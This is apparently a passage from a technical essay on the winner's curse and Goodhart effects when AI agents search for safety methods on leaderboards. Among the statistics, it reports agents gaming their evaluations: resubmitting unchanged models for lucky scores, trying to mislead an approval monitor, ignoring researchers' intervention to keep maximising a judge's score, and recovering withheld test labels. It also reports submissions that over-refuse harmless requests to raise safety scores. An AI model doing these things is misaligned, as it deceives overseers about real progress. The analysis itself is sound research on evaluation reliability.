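Decision analysts have studied the same problem under the name of the optimizer's curse, which comes from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the highest estimate should still expect disappointment. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, which is m_n for n = 3. It shrinks as the options move apart. In their *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. (The original paper has 0.22 at one standard deviation, because of an error in the simulation.)

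The remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average by the fraction that is probably error:

corrected score = average + (score − average) · s_V² / (s_V² + s_E²).

Suppose the average candidate closes 10 percent of the headroom and the winner among 150 candidates scores 39.6. With s_V = 10 and s_E = 5, the correction keeps 80 percent of the winner's lead over the average, which gives a corrected score of 33.7, give or take 4.5. With s_E = 20, a typical winner would score 69.2, and its corrected score would be 21.8, give or take 9.

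When all candidates have equally noisy scores, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the naive estimate of the winner's value and doesn't make the choice a bad one. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 40 on a quick test with s_E = 20, and another scores 35 on a long test with s_E = 5. Their corrected scores are 16 and 30, so the second is the better choice.

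Shrinkage worked well in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were on average 5.0 points larger than their leads on the held-out questions. Shrinking the measured leads with variances estimated from the logs cut this average gap to 0.6 points. Estimates from a single run were much less reliable than this average.

Technology companies make the same correction when they test product changes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Meta's experiments that estimates the spread of true effects from past tests. It shrinks very large effects less than the formula above does, to preserve the strongest signals. That makes sense if very large measured effects are usually real. On a safety leaderboard, a score far above the others may well come from a shortcut that fools the test, and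 shrinking it less would be a mistake.

### What a 200-question benchmark implies

Chen and colleagues used benchmarks that averaged about 200 test examples each. If a model gets half of 200 right-or-wrong questions correct, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. With 150 equally good candidates whose errors are independent, the best score would be too high by 2.65 standard deviations, or about 9 points. The researchers accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 gradable samples, where the best score would be about 26 points too high.

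These are points on the benchmark's own scale. An untrained model that scores 50 percent has 50 points of headroom, so a 9-point error is 18 percent of the headroom. The leaderboard score was less noisy than a single benchmark's score because it combined three to five benchmarks. If 150 candidates each truly closed 40 percent of the headroom on each of four such benchmarks, the best combined score would be too high by about 9 percent of the headroom.

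Assuming independence tends to overstate the inflation, since variants of one method tend to get the same questions wrong. If two equally good candidates disagree on only 10 percent of the 200 questions, the standard deviation that matters for ranking is 1.6 points, and the best of 150 would score only about 4 points too high on a single benchmark. Anyone with the item-level results could check which figure is closer.

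Pass-or-fail checks also select for luck. In the week-long runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected submissions that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. The winner on the 72-billion-parameter model cleared the limit by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other winner matched it to three decimal places. Among submissions near the limit, the ones with lucky ratings pass, so both winners probably refuse somewhat more than their ratings suggest.

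### Re-scoring an unchanged model

When an agent submits the same model repeatedly, s_V is zero and the best score exceeds the average only because of error. With s_E = 5, the best of 20 scores is on average 9.3 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves in an appendix that the best score is too high on average whatever the shape of the noise. The best of n scores is below a given level only if all n are, which is less likely than a single score being below it. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score, unless the scores never vary.

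For an agent that wants to top the leaderboard, scoring the winner again can work better than doing research. In the example with s_V = 10, s_E = 5 and 150 candidates, a new, independent idea has about a 1 in 250 chance of beating the winner's typical score of 29.6. Scoring the winner again has about a 1 in 5 chance because, although its first score was probably lucky, its true value is already far above average.

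Agents do notice this. Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, 26 were confirmed re-runs. In the others, agents used training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Only re-runs succeeded. One lucky re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the method that the researchers reported.

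In another alignment team's experiments, re-submission dominated an entire run. Claude agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language-model judge scored. They soon worked out how the judge graded, decided that its scores were noisy, and submitted the same text in a loop to get a new high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers then intervened and asked for good science, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with a different Claude model produced much the same behaviour. One agent that restarted with a fresh context resumed collecting data, but it went back to maximising its score as soon as it lost first place.

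The same team saw a milder version in its run on teaching a model new concepts. One agent concluded that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations in a row, though the run as a whole still made steady progress. In the run the team considered its best, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. With no higher score to gain by luck, they invented harder tests and improved their methods on those.

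Incentives probably explain why Chen and colleagues' agents produced only 26 re-runs in 1,601 methods, while the blog-post agents submitted a long series of them. Chen and colleagues' agents could still find better training methods, and a monitor had to approve each one. The blog-post agents could resubmit almost freely, and the judge's noise was large compared with any improvement they knew how to make. Telling agents the real goal may not be enough to prevent this. In one hobby project, Claude Fable was explicitly told to do well on a hidden test set, but it spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions on variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

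Ordinary shrinkage doesn't fully correct a score picked from repeated runs. Mudd and colleagues explain that selection needs no extra correction when each experiment tests a different change, but does when the experiments test a single change repeatedly and only the successes count. Suppose a model is truly 20 points better than average and an agent reports the best of 20 scorings, about 29.3. Shrinking this as a single score gives 23.5, still 3.5 points too high. Averaging all 20 scorings gives about 20, with a typical error of 1.1 points. A leaderboard can average repeated scorings automatically if it identifies unchanged models by their weights, although a copy retrained with a new seed would still count as a new entry.

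## Checking the Gaussian assumptions

The Gaussian forecast assumes that score errors are independent of true values, that very large errors are extremely rare, and that all candidates come from one population. A real leaderboard may violate any of these assumptions. Selection optimism can then grow much faster than the square root of log n, and a longer search can produce a less safe winner.

### When errors depend on true values

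Suppose a judge overrates the least safe candidates most, perhaps because they have learned to hide what they do. True value and error then have a negative covariance, c, which means that low true values tend to come with high errors. If both are still Gaussian, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true value by

(s_V² + c) / (s_V² + s_E² + 2c)

points. With c = 0, this is the fraction that shrinkage keeps. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that the expected true value of candidates above a high threshold follows this slope. They assume that true values vary more than errors, which guarantees a positive slope. The slope turns negative when c is below −s_V². Since c can't go below −s_V · s_E, that happens only if errors vary more than true values.

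The noisy test from the previous section (s_V = 10, s_E = 20) meets this condition. The table gives true values relative to the average candidate.

| Correlation of true value and error | Slope | Winner's true value, n = 150 | Winner's true value, n = 10,000 | Selection optimism, n = 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 11.8 | 17.2 | 47 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| −0.7 | −0.18 | −7.1 | −10.4 | 46 |

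In the last row, the winner is worse than the average candidate, and adding candidates makes the winner even worse. Selection optimism is almost the same in every row, so a team could forecast it correctly without noticing that its search was doing harm.

With the accurate test (s_E = 5), no correlation can reverse the slope. But a correlation of 0.5, which means the judge overrates the best candidates most, raises the optimism at n = 150 from 5.9 points to 10.0.

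Whatever the covariance, the Gaussian model predicts a straight line between score and expected true value. Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle should therefore bring as much real improvement as moving from the middle to the top. In the Petri audits by Chen and colleagues, moving from the bottom to the middle improved the rating by 2.7 points for deception and 5.3 for prompt injection, but moving from the middle to the top added nothing for deception and only 0.4 for prompt injection. These results don't fit a straight line well. There are too few audits to settle the shape of the relationship, and small models may have a limit to how safe they can get. Still, a line fitted to the whole leaderboard would have overestimated the true value at the top.

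A covariance of zero isn't enough to rule out trouble either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which true values are standard normal and the test is exactly right for any candidate more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre candidates in between, it has a Gaussian error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The covariance is zero and nothing has a heavy tail. But mediocre candidates produce nearly all the extreme scores, so the winner's true value stops improving however many candidates there are. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. It is actually 1, since the easiest way to reach an extreme score is to start from the top of the noisy range.)

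### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a power law, for example, this chance falls like 1/x^k for some fixed k.

Suppose a candidate's score of 10 is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 0 and 10, so a candidate with an extreme score is usually both good and lucky. If both follow a power law with density proportional to 1/x⁴, a split of 1 and 9 is about 60 times as likely as an even one, so one extreme draw accounts for most of the score. If errors have the heavier tail, that draw is almost always the error, and the score is very weak evidence of the true value.

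Kwa and colleagues prove two results for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of those candidates instead grows without limit.

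As selection gets harder, the true value of the selected candidates can rise before it falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. Moderate selection helps, but harder selection loses the whole gain. They found a negative correlation between score and true value among top scorers. This happens because a bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The worst candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores. With exponential errors, the expected excess is the same for every candidate, so the true value levels off instead of falling.

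In that example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a score with a 0.99 correlation with true value can safely be used to select the top 14 percent of candidates, but no fewer. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the best of 150 candidates is an even stricter selection. These estimates depend heavily on the true values being bounded. In one example where true values also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, the reversal came only at about the top one in 4 million.

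Heavy tails also make selection optimism grow faster with the number of candidates. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³, the largest of n errors grows like the cube root of n. Going from 150 candidates to 10,000 then multiplies the largest error by four, whereas the Gaussian forecast rises by 45 percent.

The worst results come from heavy tails combined with dependence between error and true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors occur mostly in bad candidates, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something similar with 100,000 recommendation algorithms and a score that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they watch. The score had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The algorithm with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best available algorithm had a true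 value of 56,539.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores that were mostly close to Gaussian, though one of their plots, from 30,000 random strings of text, was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about errors in reward models but less so about errors in safety leaderboards, because a score that stops at 100 percent can't have a heavy upper tail whatever the errors look like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the error can still have one if true values can be extremely low. A model that closes 60 percent of the headroom but does enormous damage once in deployment has an enormous score error that a plot of scores would not show.

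### When a few candidates are exploits

The Gaussian model also fails if the candidates are a mixture. Suppose a small share p of them are exploits, which score much higher on the test without being any safer, like the shortcuts in the coin example. The chance that n candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to np when n is far below 1/p, 63 percent when n is 1/p, and 95 percent when n is 3/p.

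The next table uses the accurate test (s_V = 10, s_E = 5) and gives one candidate in a thousand a bonus of 60 points. Apart from the bonus, these exploits have the same distributions of true value and error as the other candidates.

| n | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected true value | Selection optimism | Gaussian forecast of optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 14 | 4 | 3 |
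| 100 | 9% | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 13 | 41 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 94% | 8 | 59 | 8 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 13 | 63 | 9 |

These averages hide how abrupt the change is in any one run. With 1,000 candidates, the winner is either genuine, with a true value of about 29 and an optimism of 7, or an exploit, with a true value of about 3 and an optimism of 61. A team that ran 100 candidates would probably see no exploit at all, measure an optimism close to the Gaussian forecast, and conclude that the forecast was safe to extend. (The true value recovers a little at 10,000 because the list by then contains about ten exploits, and the winner tends to be one of the better ones.)

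The change is abrupt only if the bonus is large compared with the spread of ordinary scores. With a bonus of 15 points, an exploit wins only if it would score well even without the bonus. The chance that one wins is roughly 4 percent with 1,000 candidates and 7 percent with 10,000. Small bonuses are therefore much less dangerous at realistic numbers of candidates, though they are harder to spot.

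A test that is accurate on average can still give a few candidates a very large bonus. If 3 candidates in every n are exploits and the test is exactly right about all the others, each exploit's bonus can be √(n/3) times the test's typical (root-mean-square) error. For n = 150 and a typical error of 5 points, the bonus can be 35 points, and there is a 95 percent chance that the 150 candidates include at least one exploit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses such a rare option to prove that, in the worst case, the loss against the best achievable choice grows at least like the square root of n. Growth at that rate is an eightfold increase from 150 candidates to 10,000. But the proof uses a different, rarer option for each n, so the loss from a single fixed test wouldn't keep growing at this rate indefinitely, and a bounded score limits the bonus.

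### Over-refusal in the week-long runs

The clearest real example comes from the two week-long runs by Chen and colleagues on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score combined ten safety dimensions, including deception, self-harm and child safety, all rated in Petri audits. It was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the share of dimensions that improved. This makes it hard to get a high score by fixing only one problem, but it does not protect against a trick that raises every dimension at once, such as refusing more requests. The researchers expected this and rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model.

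On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest raw score was 48.02, while the best submission that passed every check scored 21.61. The top-scoring submission did better than the other on nine of the ten dimensions, but its over-refusal rating was 1.871 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.024. Every submission that scored between these two also failed the over-refusal check. Of the 73 rejections in the run, 69 involved over-refusal, and 63 involved nothing else.

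On the 72-billion-parameter model, the highest raw score was 54.42 and the best passing score was 38.66. Over-refusal contributed to 84 of the 90 rejections. A separate check found that the models with the four highest raw scores had also lost some of their ability to do school arithmetic.

Without these checks, the exploit would have won very early. In the larger run, 12 of the 227 submissions outscored the eventual winner, and all 12 over-refused. A random draw of 13 submissions would include at least one of them about half the time, and a draw of 50 would about 95 percent of the time. These figures probably understate the problem, because agents with no refusal limit would have had an incentive to push refusals further.

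Whether these submissions are exploits depends on what the developer wants. A model that refuses nearly everything does cause less harm in conversation, so its score is misleading only if the true value includes usefulness, as it does for almost any model meant for deployment.

The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark. On HarmBench, methods that failed the refusal check closed 80.1 percent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, they closed 95.2 percent, compared with 43.1 percent. The most extreme models complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, although the required minimum was 58 percent.

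A check of this kind removes the gross exploits, but selection then favours candidates that barely pass, as both winners did. Their average over-refusal ratings were above the limits, at 1.015 against 1.005 on the larger model and 1.047 against 1.024 on the smaller one. They passed because the rule rejects a submission only when its whole interval lies above the limit. An audit with fewer conversations is therefore more lenient, because its interval is wider. The excess refusals here are tiny, so the check worked well enough. An exploit that nobody has thought to check for is more worrying, because nothing would have stopped a submission that used one from winning.

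### Experiments on choosing among answers

Most of the evidence on how true value changes with n comes from best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Gao and colleagues used it in the 2022 experiment where the true score rose and then fell. They used a model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Larger reward models and more training data made the fall milder. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the gap between proxy score and true score, which suggests that the gap depends more on the quality of the test than on that of the candidates.

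Kwa and colleagues found light tails in reward models, so they suspect that the fall came from errors that depend on true value, as in the first part of this section. This is compatible with extremal Goodhart, the explanation Gao and colleagues favoured.

Later researchers have often found the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a common trend that averaging several reward models reduces but doesn't eliminate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible patterns: true value can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

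Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which pattern to expect when every answer is simply right or wrong. Two things matter: whether right answers score higher on average, which decides what happens at small n, and whether right or wrong answers have the longer upper tail, which decides what happens at large n. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. For Gaussian scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

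n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong answers.

This formula shows that the crossover is hard to predict. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 answers if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A team with a few hundred scores could not estimate the standard deviation well enough to tell these cases apart.

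Yano and colleagues then scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, so the conditions for a rise and fall are common in practice. This is good evidence that a mixture of good and bad candidates can mislead a selector even when nobody is trying to. However, the answers in each pairing were independent draws from one model, unlike submissions to a leaderboard.

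Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design of the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also varied the number of comparisons in the training data from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which they liken to choosing among independent Gaussian draws with noisy information. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

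This result supports the Gaussian model of how much a search can gain, but it supports less of the optimistic case than it might seem to. Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find the best n for each reward model, which a lab with only a proxy score can't do. The result also doesn't show how far the winner's score overstates its true value once n exceeds the best value.

### Inspecting the top of the leaderboard

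A team can look for most of these problems directly, starting by reading what the top scorers do. Exploits with large bonuses collect at the top, so the 20 highest scorers are far more likely to include one than 20 random candidates. If someone reads 20 random candidates and finds no exploits, the true share of exploits could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and at that rate a pool of 150 candidates would almost certainly contain one.

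The next step is to plot the sorted scores against the values expected from a Gaussian distribution. The points should lie near a straight line, and an upward bend at the top suggests a heavy tail or a second population. A quicker check is to look at the first candidate's lead over the second. Among 150 independent Gaussian scores, the winner leads by about a third of a standard deviation on average, and by more than a full standard deviation only about 1 time in 20. A larger lead is a good reason to examine the winner, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because a real breakthrough would look the same. The plot can also be distorted if scores climb during the search because agents build on earlier results.

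Scores that crowd just below the maximum need to be interpreted differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) treats this crowding as the bounded version of a heavy tail. Its method relies on the top score when high scores are rare and selects more cautiously when many answers score near the maximum. The method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

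Clusters are easiest to see when the team plots the score against another measurement, such as refusal rate, answer length or general ability. In the jailbreak experiments, a plot of score against compliance with harmless requests would have shown the over-refusing methods as a separate high-scoring group. When no such measurement exists, Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores alone. They treat the curve with the lower mean as the wrong answers, and stop sampling at the estimated crossover if that curve is also wider. This method improved accuracy on problems where more sampling did harm, but it requires at least 32 scores and fails if the bad candidates have the higher average score.

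When the winner is an exploit, the runner-up may well use the same one. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, a team that noticed the over-refusal only after the search would have had to discard every submission scoring from 48.02 down to 21.61 before reaching one that passed.

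## Correcting for adaptive search

AARs read the leaderboard and build on whatever scored well, so a runner-up often shares the winner's exploit. The forecasts so far assume instead that agents propose each candidate without seeing earlier scores. In adaptive search, scores reveal information about the particular test questions, which agents can use to fit their candidates to those questions. A candidate built from an earlier one also inherits its errors and merits. Either effect can make selection optimism grow faster than the square root of log n.

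### How much the scores can give away

Suppose a test has m right-or-wrong questions drawn at random from a large pool, and a candidate's true value is the share of the whole pool it would get right. Someone fixes k candidates before drawing the questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a given candidate's score misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). The chance that any of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

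ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2m) ).

With 150 candidates, 200 questions and δ = 0.05, ε is 14.7 points. With 10,000 candidates, it rises only to 18 points. This states the optimistic case as a guarantee, without a Gaussian assumption.

Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* why the guarantee fails when the person or agent proposing candidates sees the earlier scores. Each new candidate can then depend on the test questions through those scores, while Hoeffding's inequality covers only candidates chosen independently of the questions. In the worst case, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows like the square root of k/m, rather than the square root of log(k)/m. For 150 submissions and 200 questions, the square root of k/m is 0.87, compared with 0.147 for the guarantee, although the 0.87 omits a constant factor.

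Exploiting the leak takes very little skill. Suppose the evaluator withholds the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits 150 answer sheets filled in at random. About half of them score below 50 percent, and the agent reverses every answer on those. The sheets now beat chance on these questions by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The agent then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. The small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 75 percent, though it would score 50 percent on new questions.

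The table gives errors in points for a test of 200 questions.

| Scores seen, k | Guarantee for fixed candidates | Best of k random sheets | Vote of k random sheets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 150 | 15 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 11 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 14 | 50 |

The error from voting is roughly √(k/m)/π until it nears its ceiling of 50 points. Only the last sheet depends on earlier scores, so one round of feedback is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

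Better scoring rules help, but only up to a point. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) together show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer many more than m² adaptively chosen queries, where m is the number of questions in the test set. For 200 questions, m² is 40,000, far more than the number of submissions in a typical run. The proofs also assume an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data, which no AAR does.

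Voting requires agents to control their individual answers, as Wen and colleagues' agents could because they submitted lists of predictions. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted trained models and got back one combined score, which makes it much harder to raise the score on chosen questions. For such pipelines, the worst case is a poor prediction of what will happen, but the guarantee for fixed candidates doesn't apply either.

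The number of rounds matters as well as the number of candidates. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of research, includes a method whose error grows like √(r·log k / m), where r is the number of rounds in which earlier scores shape later candidates, k is the number of candidates, and m is the number of questions. The method reserves separate questions for each round. With 200 questions and 15 rounds, that leaves about 13 questions per round, which is too few to rank the candidates. But the formula suggests that testing many candidates in a few large rounds leaks less information about the questions than testing them in many small rounds.

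### Rationing the feedback

A leak can do only as much damage as the information it carries. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this into a guarantee. If everything a search learned from the test fits into B bits, the search could have gone at most 2^B ways. Each of these leads to a candidate that someone could have written down before seeing the test. The guarantee for fixed candidates therefore holds with 2^B in place of k:

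ε = √( (B·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The table applies this formula to 150 submissions and 200 questions, again with 95 percent confidence.

| What the search learns from the test | Bits | Largest error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of 150 fixed candidates scored highest | 7 | 15 |
| Whether each submission beat the best so far, with at most 7 improvements | 34 | 26 |
| The same, with any number of improvements | 149 | 52 |
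| Every exact score | about 1,150 | no useful limit |

These are guarantees against any search, however devious, and actual errors are usually much smaller.

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, limits feedback by announcing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. It rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of 0.1 only about ten times, so the agents learn little however often they submit. The error is then at most on the order of (log(km)/m)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. No leaderboard can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / m), even for candidates fixed in advance.

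The Ladder's guarantee is very weak on a small test. With 150 submissions and 200 questions, the best choice of margin guarantees an error of at most about 58 points. Lowering that bound to 12 points takes 20,000 questions. The method may still work much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary competition leaderboard, its scores quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

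Parallel agents complicate the rationing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of test questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to nine agents that share findings but each have their own Ladder. Using one Ladder for the whole team avoids this, but then most agents learn only that their own candidate didn't beat the team's best.

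Dwork and colleagues propose a different rule, Thresholdout. An agent asks whether a result on its training data also holds on the test data. If it does, the agent gets only a confirmation. If it doesn't, the agent gets a number with noise deliberately added. Thresholdout can handle a number of queries exponential in m, as long as the agent overfits no more than about m² times. It suits prediction problems, where the same measure exists for both sets. Many safety scores have no counterpart on the training data, so the rule can't be applied to them.

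### Errors that pass from parent to child

Inheritance can inflate a score even when no information about particular questions leaks. Suppose each new candidate is a variation on an old one, and its expected score differs from the old one's by a normally distributed random amount. The best of one batch of 150 variations is, on average, 2.65 standard deviations above the starting point. If the same 150 candidates are instead divided into 15 generations of 10, each made from the winner of the last, the best of each 10 gains 1.54 standard deviations on average, so 15 generations gain up to 15 × 1.54, or about 23 standard deviations.

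The share of this gain that is error depends on what the children inherit. Suppose each step changes the true value by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the systematic error by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 2. Each scoring adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 4. Scores within a generation then vary with a standard deviation of √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6, and the winner's gain divides among the three sources in proportion to their variances, as in the Gaussian forecast.

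| Search | Gain in true value | Gain in systematic error | Noise in the winner's score | Selection optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One batch of 150 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 15 generations of 10 | 61.6 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 19.5 |

Systematic error accumulates because each child starts with all of its parent's error. Noise does not accumulate, because the evaluator draws it again for each child, so only the noise in the final winner's score matters. Adaptive search is far better than one large batch here, even though its optimism is more than twice as large in points. As a share of the measured gain, the optimism falls from 56 to 24 percent.

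That changes if the real improvements run out first. Once no variation changes the true value, selection can act only on noise and systematic error. In this example, the systematic error then grows by about 1.4 points per generation, and leaderboard scores keep rising slowly.

The figure of 23 steps is an upper estimate because it assumes that a variation is as likely to help as to hurt, that later steps are as large as early ones, and that the score has no ceiling. In practice, most changes hurt. Karpathy's loop, for example, found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. If the average change lowers the score by half a step, the total falls from 23 steps to 15.6. A step may also be smaller than the difference between two ideas that agents developed separately, which would make one batch of fresh ideas look better compared with adaptive search.

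Where these assumptions hold, inherited error grows in proportion to the number of generations, which is much faster than the square root of log n. Testing 100 variations per generation instead of 10 raises the gain per generation from 1.54 to 2.51 steps, while using the same number of extra candidates to run ten times as many generations multiplies the total gain by ten. Forecasting for adaptive search therefore requires the number of generations behind the winner as well as n.

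Luck on a fixed set of questions falls between fresh noise and systematic error. A child that gives mostly the same answers as its parent keeps most of its parent's luck, but further random changes tend to erase it. Suppose a candidate guesses on 200 yes-or-no questions, and each of its ten children changes 20 answers at random. After 15 generations, the winner scores about 15 percentage points too high, compared with 9 for the best of 150 separate guesses. By then the error has almost stopped growing, because the winner has more right answers than wrong ones, so a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. This limit doesn't apply to a trick that works on any question.

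### What agents did with unlimited scores

The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, which put no limit on submissions, shows all of these effects. One agent picked the luckiest seed and trained the next generation from that model, deliberately carrying the luck forward. On the coding problems, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups tended to be correct. This is a systematic error, which agents can pass on to one another when they share findings and code.

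Agents also recovered some of the withheld test labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions, focusing on the five questions they were least certain about. Five labels can change a score by at most 2.5 percentage points on a test of 200 questions, and by less on a larger one, so the direct damage was small. But the agents found the leak that the theorems describe without being told to look for it.

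None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Only a very tight limit on submissions helped. The theory suggests this is because each exact score reveals several bits, so even a modest number of submissions can leak information. Limiting submissions doesn't prevent shortcuts that work on the first try.

### Why the worst case is rare

The usual reply is that researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years without the severe overfitting that the theory allows. In 2015, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but most improvements on the old sets carried over. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings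 in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Other work from 2019 offered explanations. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, which leaves less room for selection. Questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions. Human analysts also don't behave like adversaries, because they give most weight to recent results and stay close to what they already know.

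All of that evidence comes from people. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, which is the best evidence against the pessimistic view of adaptive search. Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but the strategy it ends up with is a list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate. If a few words are enough to convey the strategy, it can contain little information about the test questions.

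The researchers used eight datasets, covering tables of census and gene data, film reviews, images, text and human preferences between chatbot replies. A Claude Opus agent, the explorer, repeatedly edited a training script for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a validation score. The researchers also kept a holdout set that no agent saw. The validation and holdout scores moved closely together throughout on all eight datasets.

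In the first experiment, each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A third agent, the reproducer, got this summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. The reproducer came within 5 percent of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Doubling the summary to 64 tokens gave the same count, and the three failures were on the image datasets. On six datasets, the researchers also ran reproducers with no summary. These did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information. One strategy for training a language model involved about 30 non-default choices and could be reproduced from a 16-token summary, but not from an 8-token one.

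The formal guarantee for this experiment only limits overfitting to about 20 points with 5,000 validation examples, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows an enormous number of 32-token messages. The empirical evidence is stronger, since a gain that depended on quirks of the validation set should have disappeared when an agent without access to that set rebuilt the model.

The second experiment restricted what the explorer saw. Instead of a score, it got one bit per submission, saying whether the new model beat the best so far. The explorers did as well on the holdout data as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. For the five classification tasks, the researchers fixed a budget of 50 submissions and 7 improvements in advance. The error at the j-th improvement is then, with high probability, at most

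ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2m) ),

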